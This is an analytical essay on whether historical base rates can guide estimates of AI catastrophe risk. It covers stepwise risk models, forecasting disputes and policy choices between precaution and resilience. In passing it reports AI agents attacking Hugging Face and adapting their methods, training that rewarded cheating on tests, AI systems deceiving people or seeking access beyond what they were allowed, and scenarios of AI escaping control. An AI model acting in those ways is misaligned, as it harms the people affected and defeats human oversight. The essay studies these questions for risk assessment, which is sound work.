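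Published research gives some evidence of how often arguments fail. One statistical model suggests that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if every paper received the scrutiny given to papers in leading journals. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying. So the arguments about a disaster belong to a historical class even if the disaster itself does not. This includes arguments for an AI catastrophe, which are longer and less tested than most published calculations and probably contain more serious flaws.

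### Recombinant DNA and nanomachines

In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to pause some experiments that joined DNA from different species. They worried, for example, that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread. As far as they knew, no such organism had ever existed. The following February, about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous. Some of these experiments would have to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory.

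Researchers then tested the steps an accident would require. The bacterium would have to get into a person, survive in the gut and pass on its new genes in a form that caused disease. When volunteers swallowed the standard laboratory strain, it survived only briefly. In 1979 a team reported that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus did not infect the mice that ate them. The American authorities relaxed their rules over the next few years.

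The biologists had no frequencies at first, but they could measure them because each step had a version that was safe to test. They disagreed more about whether bacteria already took up DNA from higher organisms in nature. The microbiologist Bernard Davis argued that gut bacteria had been taking up DNA from dead human cells throughout our history. Robert Sinsheimer, a molecular biologist, thought that a natural barrier separated bacteria from higher organisms and that the new methods breached it. The step-by-step tests were valuable because they did not depend on whether Davis or Sinsheimer was right.

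Self-replicating nanomachines are harder to assess because nobody has built one. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler imagined microscopic machines that double in number every thousand seconds and, given enough material, would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. This danger has had no chance to occur, so the absence of a disaster is not evidence of how such machines would behave, and the case does not belong on the list of failed alarms.

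As with the atmosphere, the best assessment relied on physics. In 2000 Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, calculated that machines consuming all living matter would give off a lot of heat. To warm the planet by only about 4°C, they would have to take about 20 months, and faster machines would be easier to detect. Bacteria also provide some evidence, since they have copied themselves for billions of years without eating everything. But they need particular foods, and other organisms eat them. Their record is reassuring only if the machines would face similar limits, and machines with a different chemistry might not.

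### Estimating a biological attack step by step

The fullest recent attempt to estimate an AI risk in steps concerns people who might use AI to make biological weapons. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, call the base rate of successful sophisticated attacks in modern times "effectively zero". They divide an attack into six stages, from planning and acquiring materials to delivery and evading detection. If *p*ᵢ is the chance of completing stage *i* after completing all the earlier ones, the attack succeeds with probability

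P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chances are 90, 20, 30, 10, 20 and 50 percent. The attack would then succeed about once in 1,850 attempts. An AI system that made planning certain to succeed would raise this only to about once in 1,670. One that doubled the chances at the three hardest stages would raise it to about once in 230. The effect depends on which stages AI helps with. Anterola and colleagues find that it has so far helped most with information and least with physical work, but they warn that laboratory automation and biological design tools are weakening the remaining barriers.

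Multiplying can also make a risk look too small. If there are several ways to complete a stage, the attacker needs only one of them to work. When three independent routes each have a 10 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 27 percent. Someone who considers only one route will underestimate the chance of completing the stage by almost two-thirds.

A subtler mistake is to ignore that success at one stage is evidence of the attacker's skill. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and complete any stage 90 percent of the time, while the rest do so 10 percent of the time. Using the average of 50 percent for each of ten stages would give an overall success rate of 0.1 percent. The true rate is about 17 percent, because nearly everyone who completes the first few stages is skilled. Anterola and colleagues allow for this by estimating the chance of success at each stage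 for a given level of skill, assuming success at all earlier stages.

Their main difficulty is that they cannot check the numbers against real attacks. Some evidence bears on particular stages. Recent models score about 52 percent on a test of practical virology, while experts average about 22 percent. But a 2024 experiment by the research organization RAND found no significant difference between attack plans made with the AI models of the time and plans made without them. In Anthropic's trials, two successive models raised the scores of people's written protocols by factors of 1.82 and 1.97, and a third seemed slightly less helpful than the second. The samples were small, so these differences may be noise. Anterola and colleagues conclude that the figures for the stages are structured expert guesses, and they decline to propose a numerical safety threshold based on them.

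Hacking is easier to estimate because it happens all the time. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, using incident data and expert estimates. The AI systems of the time increased the estimated harm in seven of them. Even so, they advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of completing a stage of an attack.

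These cases suggest that having measurable steps is a matter of degree. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar point about the engineers who advised against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* before it broke apart in 1986. They also had no large statistical trials and had to rely on judgement. The paper argues that there is no alternative to such rough estimates when a decision is unavoidable. That is a good reason to make them, but not to trust them as much as estimates based on data.

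### How AI measures up

The table applies the criteria to an AI catastrophe and treats the four conditions that contained past harms separately.

| Criterion | Does AI meet it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| New mechanism | Yes among technologies, no among living things | Earlier machines did not look for ways past a barrier, but people and animals do |
| Damage need not stay local | Yes | Software can reach computers worldwide, as worms have |
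| Little time to respond | Partly | Agents work quickly, but people at Hugging Face were able to cut them off |
| No learning from failures | Only for the final failure | Companies can learn from small incidents, but nobody could learn from extinction |
| A cause that adapts to defences | Yes | Agents change their methods when one fails, as human attackers do |
| No steps with frequencies | Partly | Researchers can test hacking and self-copying, but not the last steps |
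| No natural experiment | Partly | Humans displaced many other animals, but those animals had not designed them |

AI doesn't fully meet any of the three necessary criteria, so it is not outside every historical class. But it is well outside the class of feared technologies, and no other class covers the whole route to catastrophe. Computer worms, for example, are evidence about whether people could remove an AI that had spread, but not about whether it would try to spread.

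People assessing AI risk also lack the main advantage that physicists had in 1945. The physicists could compare energy gained with energy lost because well-tested laws applied to both. No comparable law limits what an agent will try to do or how well people will respond. Physics does limit how much computing power an AI can use, but nobody knows how much it would need to escape human control.

In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe by dividing it into six steps, each assuming the earlier ones had happened. He gave a 65 percent chance that it would be possible by 2070 to build capable AI agents that plan strategically, and an 80 percent chance that people would have strong incentives to build them. He gave a 40 percent chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones, and a 65 percent chance that some of the unsafe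 systems would seek power and do great damage. Finally, he gave a 40 percent chance that this would grow until humanity lost control, and a 95 percent chance that losing control would be a catastrophe. Multiplied together, these give about 5 percent. He later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

None of the six figures was a measured frequency, and small disagreements about them compound. Reducing each figure by a third gives about 0.45 percent, less than a tenth of his result. But the list shows where people disagree. Tests of current agents now provide evidence about how often systems seek access they should not have, though nothing directly tests whether humanity would permanently lose control.

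### When a combination is new

A pessimist may accept that each of AI's features has a precedent but argue that the combination has none. This can be a sound argument. If *B* is a disaster and *C* and *D* are two features, the frequencies P(*B* | *C*) and P(*B* | *D*) do not determine P(*B* | *C* and *D*). Many people safely take a sedative or an opioid painkiller on its own, but both drugs slow breathing, and together they can stop it.

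Most combinations are not like this. Adding a camera to a telephone created a device that no one had owned before, but it did not make calls more dangerous. A forecaster can ask what kept each precedent under control, and whether another part of the combination would remove that restraint. If it would, the combination changes the process and the separate records no longer apply as they stand. Otherwise, the forecaster can keep using them.

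AI's features do seem to interact in this way. Pathogens copy themselves but cannot anticipate a health department's next move. A guard dog can look for a gap in the fence, but it cannot copy itself, so its owner has only one dog to catch. Companies can do more than any one person, but they act at human speed and need employees who may refuse. An AI agent that could copy itself would be harder to switch off than a single agent and harder to outwit than a virus. If it also surpassed human ability, people might not recognize its plans in time.

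Features can also weaken one another. The most capable models, for example, are harder to copy because they need scarce processors. A pessimist therefore has to show that the features strengthen one another overall, rather than just list them.

Humans are a loose precedent for the combination too. They are agents that reproduce and that surpassed the animals they displaced, but they do not make exact copies of themselves.

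### Whether the novelty claim is self-sealing

A 2026 Substack essay, *But AI is Different*, objects that nothing could count against the claim of novelty. In the three exchanges it describes, the pessimist answers each example by imagining a stronger system. When someone points out that people have controlled enslaved populations for millennia, the pessimist replies that a superintelligence would be more powerful and more alien. When someone notes that humans and chimpanzees do not single-mindedly maximize anything, the reply is that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way to. When someone observes that AI progress depends on building more computing capacity, the reply is that a more advanced system would get around that limit.

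The essay concludes that "AI is different" is a philosophical premise that no observation can change. It says this is why well-informed people's estimates of the risk range from 1 to 50 percent. It adds that historians still disagree about the causes of past events, such as the end of slavery, even with full archives, so predicting an unprecedented system by argument alone should be even harder.

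One commenter replied that the record of earlier technologies is a good guide to some questions, such as how quickly AI will spread through the economy, but not to others. Electricity and television did not automate all mental work, but the commenter thought it would be odd to conclude that AI cannot, since there is a much clearer way for AI to do so. On whether humans will lose power to AI, the commenter saw no good alternative to conceptual reasoning, and recommended humility because people can easily be confused in either direction. Another commenter, who claims to be an AI agent, said that the objection applies equally to people who are sure that AI is like earlier cases.

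The first reply shows why people have to use conceptual arguments, but not that those arguments are reliable. The second reply is right that optimists can protect their view in the same way. If an optimist blames every incident on a careless company, no incident could show that AI was hard to control.

Some observations can bear on the claim, contrary to the objection. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, the sceptic El Louadi (2025) listed three that nobody had made as of November 2025: sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness, and misalignment that developers could not fix. The evidence has since shifted on the first two. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research, although people still direct the work. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed at least a limited form of strategic awareness in their planning. El Louadi's view still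 holds on the third, since OpenAI greatly reduced the bad behaviour by restoring ordinary safeguards.

We can also use probability theory to tell whether someone's view is self-sealing. Suppose a pessimist thinks there is a 60 percent chance of a serious incident this year if AI is relevantly new, and a 30 percent chance if it is not. An incident would double her odds that AI is relevantly new. After a year without one, she would have to multiply those odds by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. If she started at 50 percent, she would go up to 67 percent after an incident and down to 36 percent after a year without one.

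Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may say that a dangerous system would behave well until it was strong enough to win, so a year without incidents is little evidence of safety. That is possible, but it means she expects almost as few incidents if AI is dangerous as if it is safe, and therefore can't treat an incident as strong evidence for her view.

### Observations that would count

These observations would support the claim that AI is new in ways that affect the risk:

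- An AI system keeps copies of itself running on other people's computers for months while defenders try to remove them.
- Safeguards that worked on one generation of models keep failing on the next, even after companies strengthen them.
- AI systems go on producing better successors after people stop contributing ideas.
- Serious incidents become more frequent relative to the amount of use.

These would count against it:

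- Attempts to escape from tests become rarer, and easier to stop, over several generations of more capable models.
- Agents that run important systems for years fail about as often, and as badly, as ordinary software.
- Defenders who use AI reduce the number of successful attacks, including attacks by AI agents.
- The gains from automated research fade when companies stop adding computing power.

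Both sides would need to agree in advance on dates, thresholds and the strength of the systems. Otherwise a pessimist could always say that the systems were not yet strong enough, and an optimist that the safeguards had not been applied properly. Even with such an agreement, one result may change few minds, as the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration suggested.

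## Whether novelty raises the probability of catastrophe or only the uncertainty

Suppose pessimists are right that the record of feared technologies is a poor guide to AI. People would then have no base rate but would still have to decide how worried to be. Some writers see this uncertainty as a reason for calm, and others as a reason for alarm.

### Cowen's radical agnosticism

The economist Tyler Cowen made a well-known case for calm in his 2023 Marginal Revolution post *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*. He thinks AI will end a long period without radical technological change, the only kind most living Americans have known. But nobody foresaw the long-term effects of fire, the printing press or fossil fuels, and he thinks nobody can foresee AI's. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism," which treats every specific scenario as unlikely. On this view,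 human extinction is "a distant possibility, just like every other future."

Cowen also distrusts long arguments about AI risk. He thinks people who keep reasoning about AI tend to talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is much easier to describe than a complicated future without it. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen (2023) argues that the worriers bear the burden of proof, need a more convincing case, and are too willing to empower the state.

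In his Astral Codex Ten reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander describes the fallacy as reasoning that because nobody knows what will happen, everything will be fine. He imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth, and argues that not knowing what the aliens wanted would hardly be a reason to relax.

Alexander tries three ways to make Cowen's argument work. Cowen might mean that things rarely kill all of humanity, so only strong evidence should move us from a very low base rate. Alexander replies that someone could just as well count human ancestors, and he says more intelligent successors wiped out about a dozen of them. He uses this example only to show how easy it is to find an alternative to the list of inventions, and its history is shaky. For example, *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* seem to have coexisted in the same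 part of Africa for several hundred thousand years.

Cowen might instead mean that extinction must be unlikely because it is only one of many scenarios. But by that reasoning, Alexander could make the starship safer just by imagining more kinds of harmless aliens. Or Cowen might mean that people should treat an unproven danger as nonexistent. Alexander compares this to doctors who said early in the Covid pandemic that there was no evidence of the virus spreading between humans, before anyone had studied the question.

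Cowen's post also contains a better argument, which Alexander doesn't address. Cowen imagines a critic asking whether he would board a plane if he had no idea whether it could land safely. He answers that people can't choose to stay on the ground, because the stable world they are used to is ending anyway, and AI may help with other threats to humanity. This is an argument about which option to choose, and he is right that a future without AI is uncertain too. But comparing the options still requires numbers. Suppose other threats carry a 2 percent chance of catastrophe this century, and AI would halve it. AI would then lower the total risk only if its own risk were below about 1 percent, and "distant possibility" could mean more or less than that.

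### Why ignorance doesn't yield a probability

Pessimists can make the opposite mistake by assuming that outcomes are picked at random. Hardly any of the possible arrangements of matter contain people, but that doesn't make it almost certain that an AI powerful enough to rearrange the world would leave no people in it. Hardly any arrangements of steel and rubber are cars, yet car factories produce cars nearly every time because they don't choose arrangements at random. AI companies don't either, although they have less control over the result than a car maker does.

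Both mistakes rely on the principle of indifference. Under this principle, a forecaster who has *n* possible outcomes, and no reason to favour any of them, assigns each a probability of 1/*n*. This works well for dice, because the faces are physically alike and everyone lists the same six outcomes. With AI, forecasters can list the possible outcomes differently and so arrive at different probabilities.

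| Outcomes on the list | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe, no catastrophe | 50% |
| Extinction, permanent loss of control, neither | 67% |
| Catastrophe, great prosperity, slow progress, stagnation | 25% |
| Catastrophe and 99 other scenarios | 1% |

Alexander objects to this when Cowen seems to do it, but he recommends something similar himself. He says that if you know nothing about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic," you should give it a probability of 50 percent. Suppose all you know about the colour of bloxors is that each has only one. His rule then gives a 50 percent chance each to the next one being red, blue or green, which adds up to 150 percent. Alexander doesn't use the rule for AI, though. He puts the chance of extinction at 33 percent and says he reached that figure by thinking about the question a lot.

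The same problem arises for a forecaster who is unsure what the risk is. If she considers every risk from 0 to 100 percent equally likely, her average is 50 percent. If she instead considers every order of magnitude from one in a million up to certainty equally likely, half of her belief lies below 0.1 percent and her average is about 7 percent. The averages differ even though she knows the same amount about AI in both cases.

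### What the risk would be if AI is different

A forecaster who doubts the base rate can write her estimate as

p = s·b + (1 − s)·q,

where *s* is the probability that AI belongs with past technologies, *b* is the catastrophe rate for that class, and *q* is the risk if AI doesn't belong there. Ord and colleagues used a formula of the same form for safety arguments that might be flawed. The table assumes that *b* is 0.1 percent.

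| Risk if AI is different (*q*) | Total risk if *s* = 0.9 | Total risk if *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.19% | 0.55% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 5% |
| 50% | 5.1% | 25% |

If *q* is 10 percent, even a forecaster who is 90 percent sure that AI belongs with past technologies should put the risk at about 1.1 percent, eleven times the base rate. Nearly all of that risk comes from the one-in-ten chance that she is wrong. Evidence of novelty can change her estimate of *s*, but she can't learn *q* from it. In the top row, novelty slightly lowers the estimated risk.

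The formula also shows what someone has to believe to reach a given total. At an *s* of 0.5, Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent requires a *q* of about 20 percent or more. At 0.9, it requires near-certainty that AI would cause a catastrophe if it is different. An optimist who also sets *s* at 0.9 and wants a total below 0.2 percent has to argue that *q* is below about 1.1 percent.

### How wider uncertainty moves an estimate

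Novelty can also make a forecaster less sure of her own figure. This effect is easier to see in log-odds, the natural logarithm of an event's odds (the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't). A probability of 0.1 percent has log-odds of about −6.9, 50 percent has log-odds of 0, and 90 percent has log-odds of about 2.2. Because log-odds have no upper or lower limit, she can represent her uncertainty as a bell curve centered on any value.

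Suppose an optimist's median is 0.1 percent, with a standard deviation of 2. She is about two-thirds confident that the right figure lies between 0.014 and 0.73 percent. She should base decisions on the mean of her distribution, just as someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0 or 1 percent should act as if it were 0.5 percent. Her mean is about 0.6 percent, because the true figure can be much further above 0.1 percent than below it.

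| Median | Mean, standard deviation 1 | Mean, standard deviation 2 | Mean, standard deviation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 87% | 80% | 74% |

Greater uncertainty therefore pulls both extremes towards the middle, just as the chance of a flawed argument does. So novelty can raise a very low probability of catastrophe just by increasing the uncertainty. But greater uncertainty cannot bring the two sides together, because at a standard deviation of 2 the optimist's 0.6 percent is still less than a hundredth of the pessimist's 80 percent. The size of the effect also depends on the shape of the curve. If the optimist had good reason to think the risk couldn't exceed 1 percent, her mean would rise much less.

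### How Yudkowsky and Soares reach a high figure

Pessimists who think catastrophe is likely need reasons for a high *q*. The fullest popular statement of those reasons is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In her review for The Argument, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the journalist Kelsey Piper accepts their premise that a superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to. She compares human plans for containing one to small children plotting to outwit their parents. But Yudkowsky and Soares need further premises to conclude that a superintelligence would destroy humanity.

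One argument is that few goals are safe. An AI could kill people without hating them, by taking the oxygen in the atmosphere for another use, giving off too much waste heat, or trying to stop anyone from building a rival. Yudkowsky and Soares think current training methods are far too crude to give an AI one of the rare goals that would leave people alive.

Piper replies that training produces some behaviour reliably. An AI system gives the right answer to two plus two every time, and she isn't convinced that shaping what an AI wants must be so much harder. The rarity of safe goals also matters less if training doesn't pick goals at random. But training can favour the wrong goal. OpenAI's training rewarded cheating on tests, and some of the company's agents later attacked Hugging Face. The premise is therefore plausible but far from certain, and Piper says the book left her as unsure about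 it as before.

Yudkowsky and Soares also hold that the first attempt must succeed, since nobody would survive a failure to learn from it. One reply is that companies build many weaker systems first and can learn from those. Piper notes that people understand the dangers much better than they did five years earlier, partly because they have caught AI systems trying to deceive them. These lessons help only if they still apply to stronger systems. They would help least if a company built superintelligence overnight by accident, and Piper considers the argument that this would happen the weakest part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

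Piper points out that the book barely defends another premise, that nobody will soon be able to build a superintelligence that answers questions well but has no long-term goals of its own. She guesses that companies will build systems that are superhuman in some respects but not in general.

Suppose a reader gives each of these three premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold. If the probabilities are 90, 95 and 90 percent, *q* is about 77 percent. If they are 50, 50 and 40 percent, *q* is 10 percent, so a reader who doubts every premise can still arrive at a figure that most people would consider alarming.

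### Can such numbers guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore all such figures. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, from their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, describes three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. A forecaster can count similar past events, as car insurers do. She can deduce the figure from a reliable model, as Sherlock Holmes does when he knows that a jewel is in one of six busts and the thief has not yet found it. Otherwise, she can only offer her judgement and point to her track record.

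Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these methods works for extinction by AI. No past event is similar enough, and there is no theory like the physics that lets astronomers estimate the risk from asteroids. Personal judgements vary enormously, and some participants' estimates in the Persuasion Tournament were still more than a hundredfold apart after months of discussion. People who agree on a number may still disagree about what it means. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the risk at only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor say that this is about a thousand times too high to count as optimism.

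Narayanan and Kapoor use two imaginary forecasters, F and G, to show that a track record wouldn't help. The two predict different sets of events. The true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, and both forecasters know them. F always reports the true probability. G does the same, except that he never goes below 1 percent, so he greatly exaggerates the probability of very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate how many forecasts it would take before F had a 95 percent chance of getting the better score. It would take about a hundred million under the logarithmic rule, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and about a trillion under the Brier score, which averages the squared errors. They conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who overestimates rare risks.

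This conclusion is too strong. The numbers are so large mainly because F and G predict different events, and luck in which events each one gets hides the small difference in their skill. If they predicted the same events, roughly 100,000 would be enough under either rule. Only the events to which G assigns a 1 percent probability matter, and about a thousand of those would be enough. A patient organizer could collect that many questions about rare events.

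The organizer would still have learned only how F and G do on questions that have answers, and a record on elections or storms is weak evidence of skill at predicting extinction. This other objection by Narayanan and Kapoor holds up better. They also suspect that published estimates are too high, because people worried about AI are drawn to forecasting as well as to AI safety. They leave aside reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom. One reader asked how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI would probably increase the risk if nobody can estimate it.

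### Using a range instead of a number

A forecaster who can't justify a single figure can use imprecise probabilities, which means holding a set of probabilities and reasoning with all of them at once. Suppose one urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, while another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. You could give drawing a red ball a probability of 50 percent for the first urn and the whole range from 0 to 100 percent for the second. Using 50 percent for both would hide how much less you know about the second.

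For AI, a forecaster might accept any *s* from 0.5 to 0.9 and any *q* from 1 to 20 percent. With a *b* of 0.1 percent, the total risk then lies between about 0.2 and 10 percent. Some decisions are the same across that range. Suppose independent safety tests would cut the risk by a tenth, and would be worth their cost if they removed a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. They are then worthwhile at any risk above 0.1 percent, so everyone whose estimate falls in the range should support them. A long ban might halve the risk but cost so much that it would have to remove 2 percentage points to be worthwhile. That requires a risk above 4 percent, so people whose estimates fall in the range will disagree about the ban.

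Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this view. They acknowledge that a forecaster's belief is usually a wide range and want policies that suit a range of estimates. To identify such policies, a government needs some idea of how far the range extends, so it can't ignore the estimates altogether.

*Big Bang, Low Bar*, by the philosopher Huw Price, cites a case in which risk estimates differed by a factor of a thousand. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. The shuttles flew 135 missions, and two ended in disaster. The engineers' rough figure was a much better guide than the managers' target, and ignoring both because they disagreed would have meant losing a useful estimate.

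But the ends of a probability range need reasons too. A range from 0 to 100 percent gives no guidance, and evidence may never narrow it, because some of the starting probabilities in it are so extreme that evidence hardly changes them. Surveys don't supply good limits either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk 2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5 percent, with the middle 90 percent of answers running from 0 to 70 percent. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, and the middle 90 percent of their answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The models' closer agreement doesn't justify a narrower range, since Kauk thinks they are probably repeating an average of what people have written, including published surveys.

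### Precaution and resilience

When a range doesn't settle a decision, people need another rule. One is precaution, which means restricting a dangerous activity before anyone has shown that it will do harm. Price defends a version in which the threshold for taking a risk seriously falls as the possible damage grows. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, roughly one per 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten humanity. The low end of the 0.2 to 10 percent range is 20,000 times that limit.

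Taken far enough, this rule would forbid almost anything, because someone can always describe a disaster so large that even a tiny probability of it seems intolerable. Weitzman's dismal theorem has the same problem. Price replies that the probabilities people give for AI are far from tiny. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, enforced like the treaties on nuclear weapons. As Piper explains Yudkowsky's view, people who thought a plane had an even chance of crashing would ground it first and investigate afterwards. That is sensible when the chance of a crash is 50 percent, but much less obviously so when it is 0.2 percent.

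Narayanan and Kapoor argue for resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They set out their proposal in Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is abnormal enough to justify extraordinary rules. They call an intervention more extraordinary the more it:

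- restricts an activity before there is evidence of harm;
- limits the freedom of people who aren't responsible for the harm;
- bypasses the normal process of government, for example through emergency powers.

They think such interventions would work badly for AI. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and even military force, and it was feasible only because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and they estimate that freely available models are only months behind the best ones. If restrictions delay the spread of AI so briefly, governments will have to keep tightening them. They add that a society that relied on restrictions would be very vulnerable if a breakthrough suddenly made powerful models cheap.

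They would rather pay people to find and report software flaws, help hospitals and power grids defend themselves, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. In the 1990s, the US government tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. It later dropped most of those controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Automated tools that anyone could download have also long found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and they became a standard part of defence.

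Society survived the harms in all of those examples, which mostly involve people misusing a technology. In a 2026 essay whose title begins *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, the AI safety researcher David Krueger objects that resilience is meaningless if humanity goes extinct. His objection holds for recovery, but some resilience measures could also prevent a catastrophe by blocking a step toward it. For example, they would make it harder for an AI to break into a power grid or order dangerous DNA.

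Resilience can also conflict with precaution. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some of the measures they favour could make a superintelligence harder to control. The table compares the likely results of four kinds of measure if the risk of catastrophe is negligible and if it is high.

| Measure | If the risk is negligible | If the risk is high |
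|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and research on AI risks | Modest cost, better information | Earlier warning |
| Stronger defences for computers and laboratories | Fewer ordinary attacks | Blocks some routes to catastrophe |
| Free release of powerful models | More competition, and defenders can use them | Nobody can recall a dangerous model |
| Ban on superintelligence | Gives up large benefits | Could prevent the catastrophe |

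The first two are worth doing on almost any estimate of the risk, so people who disagree about the estimate can still support them. Whether the other two are worth doing depends on how large the risk is, as does the choice between precaution and resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend cautiously promoting open models for now, while being ready to change course. But a government can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so it would have to identify the danger before release. A ban is easier to reverse, but some people might die before it is lifted because it kept a new medicine from them.

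Changing course also requires officials who understand AI and have the legal power to act. The 2026 proposal *Radical Optionality* argues that governments will need years to build that capacity, so they must start before the most powerful systems exist. Narayanan and Kapoor also want more technical expertise in government, but they concede that the United States has been slow to adopt even the measures both sides agree on.
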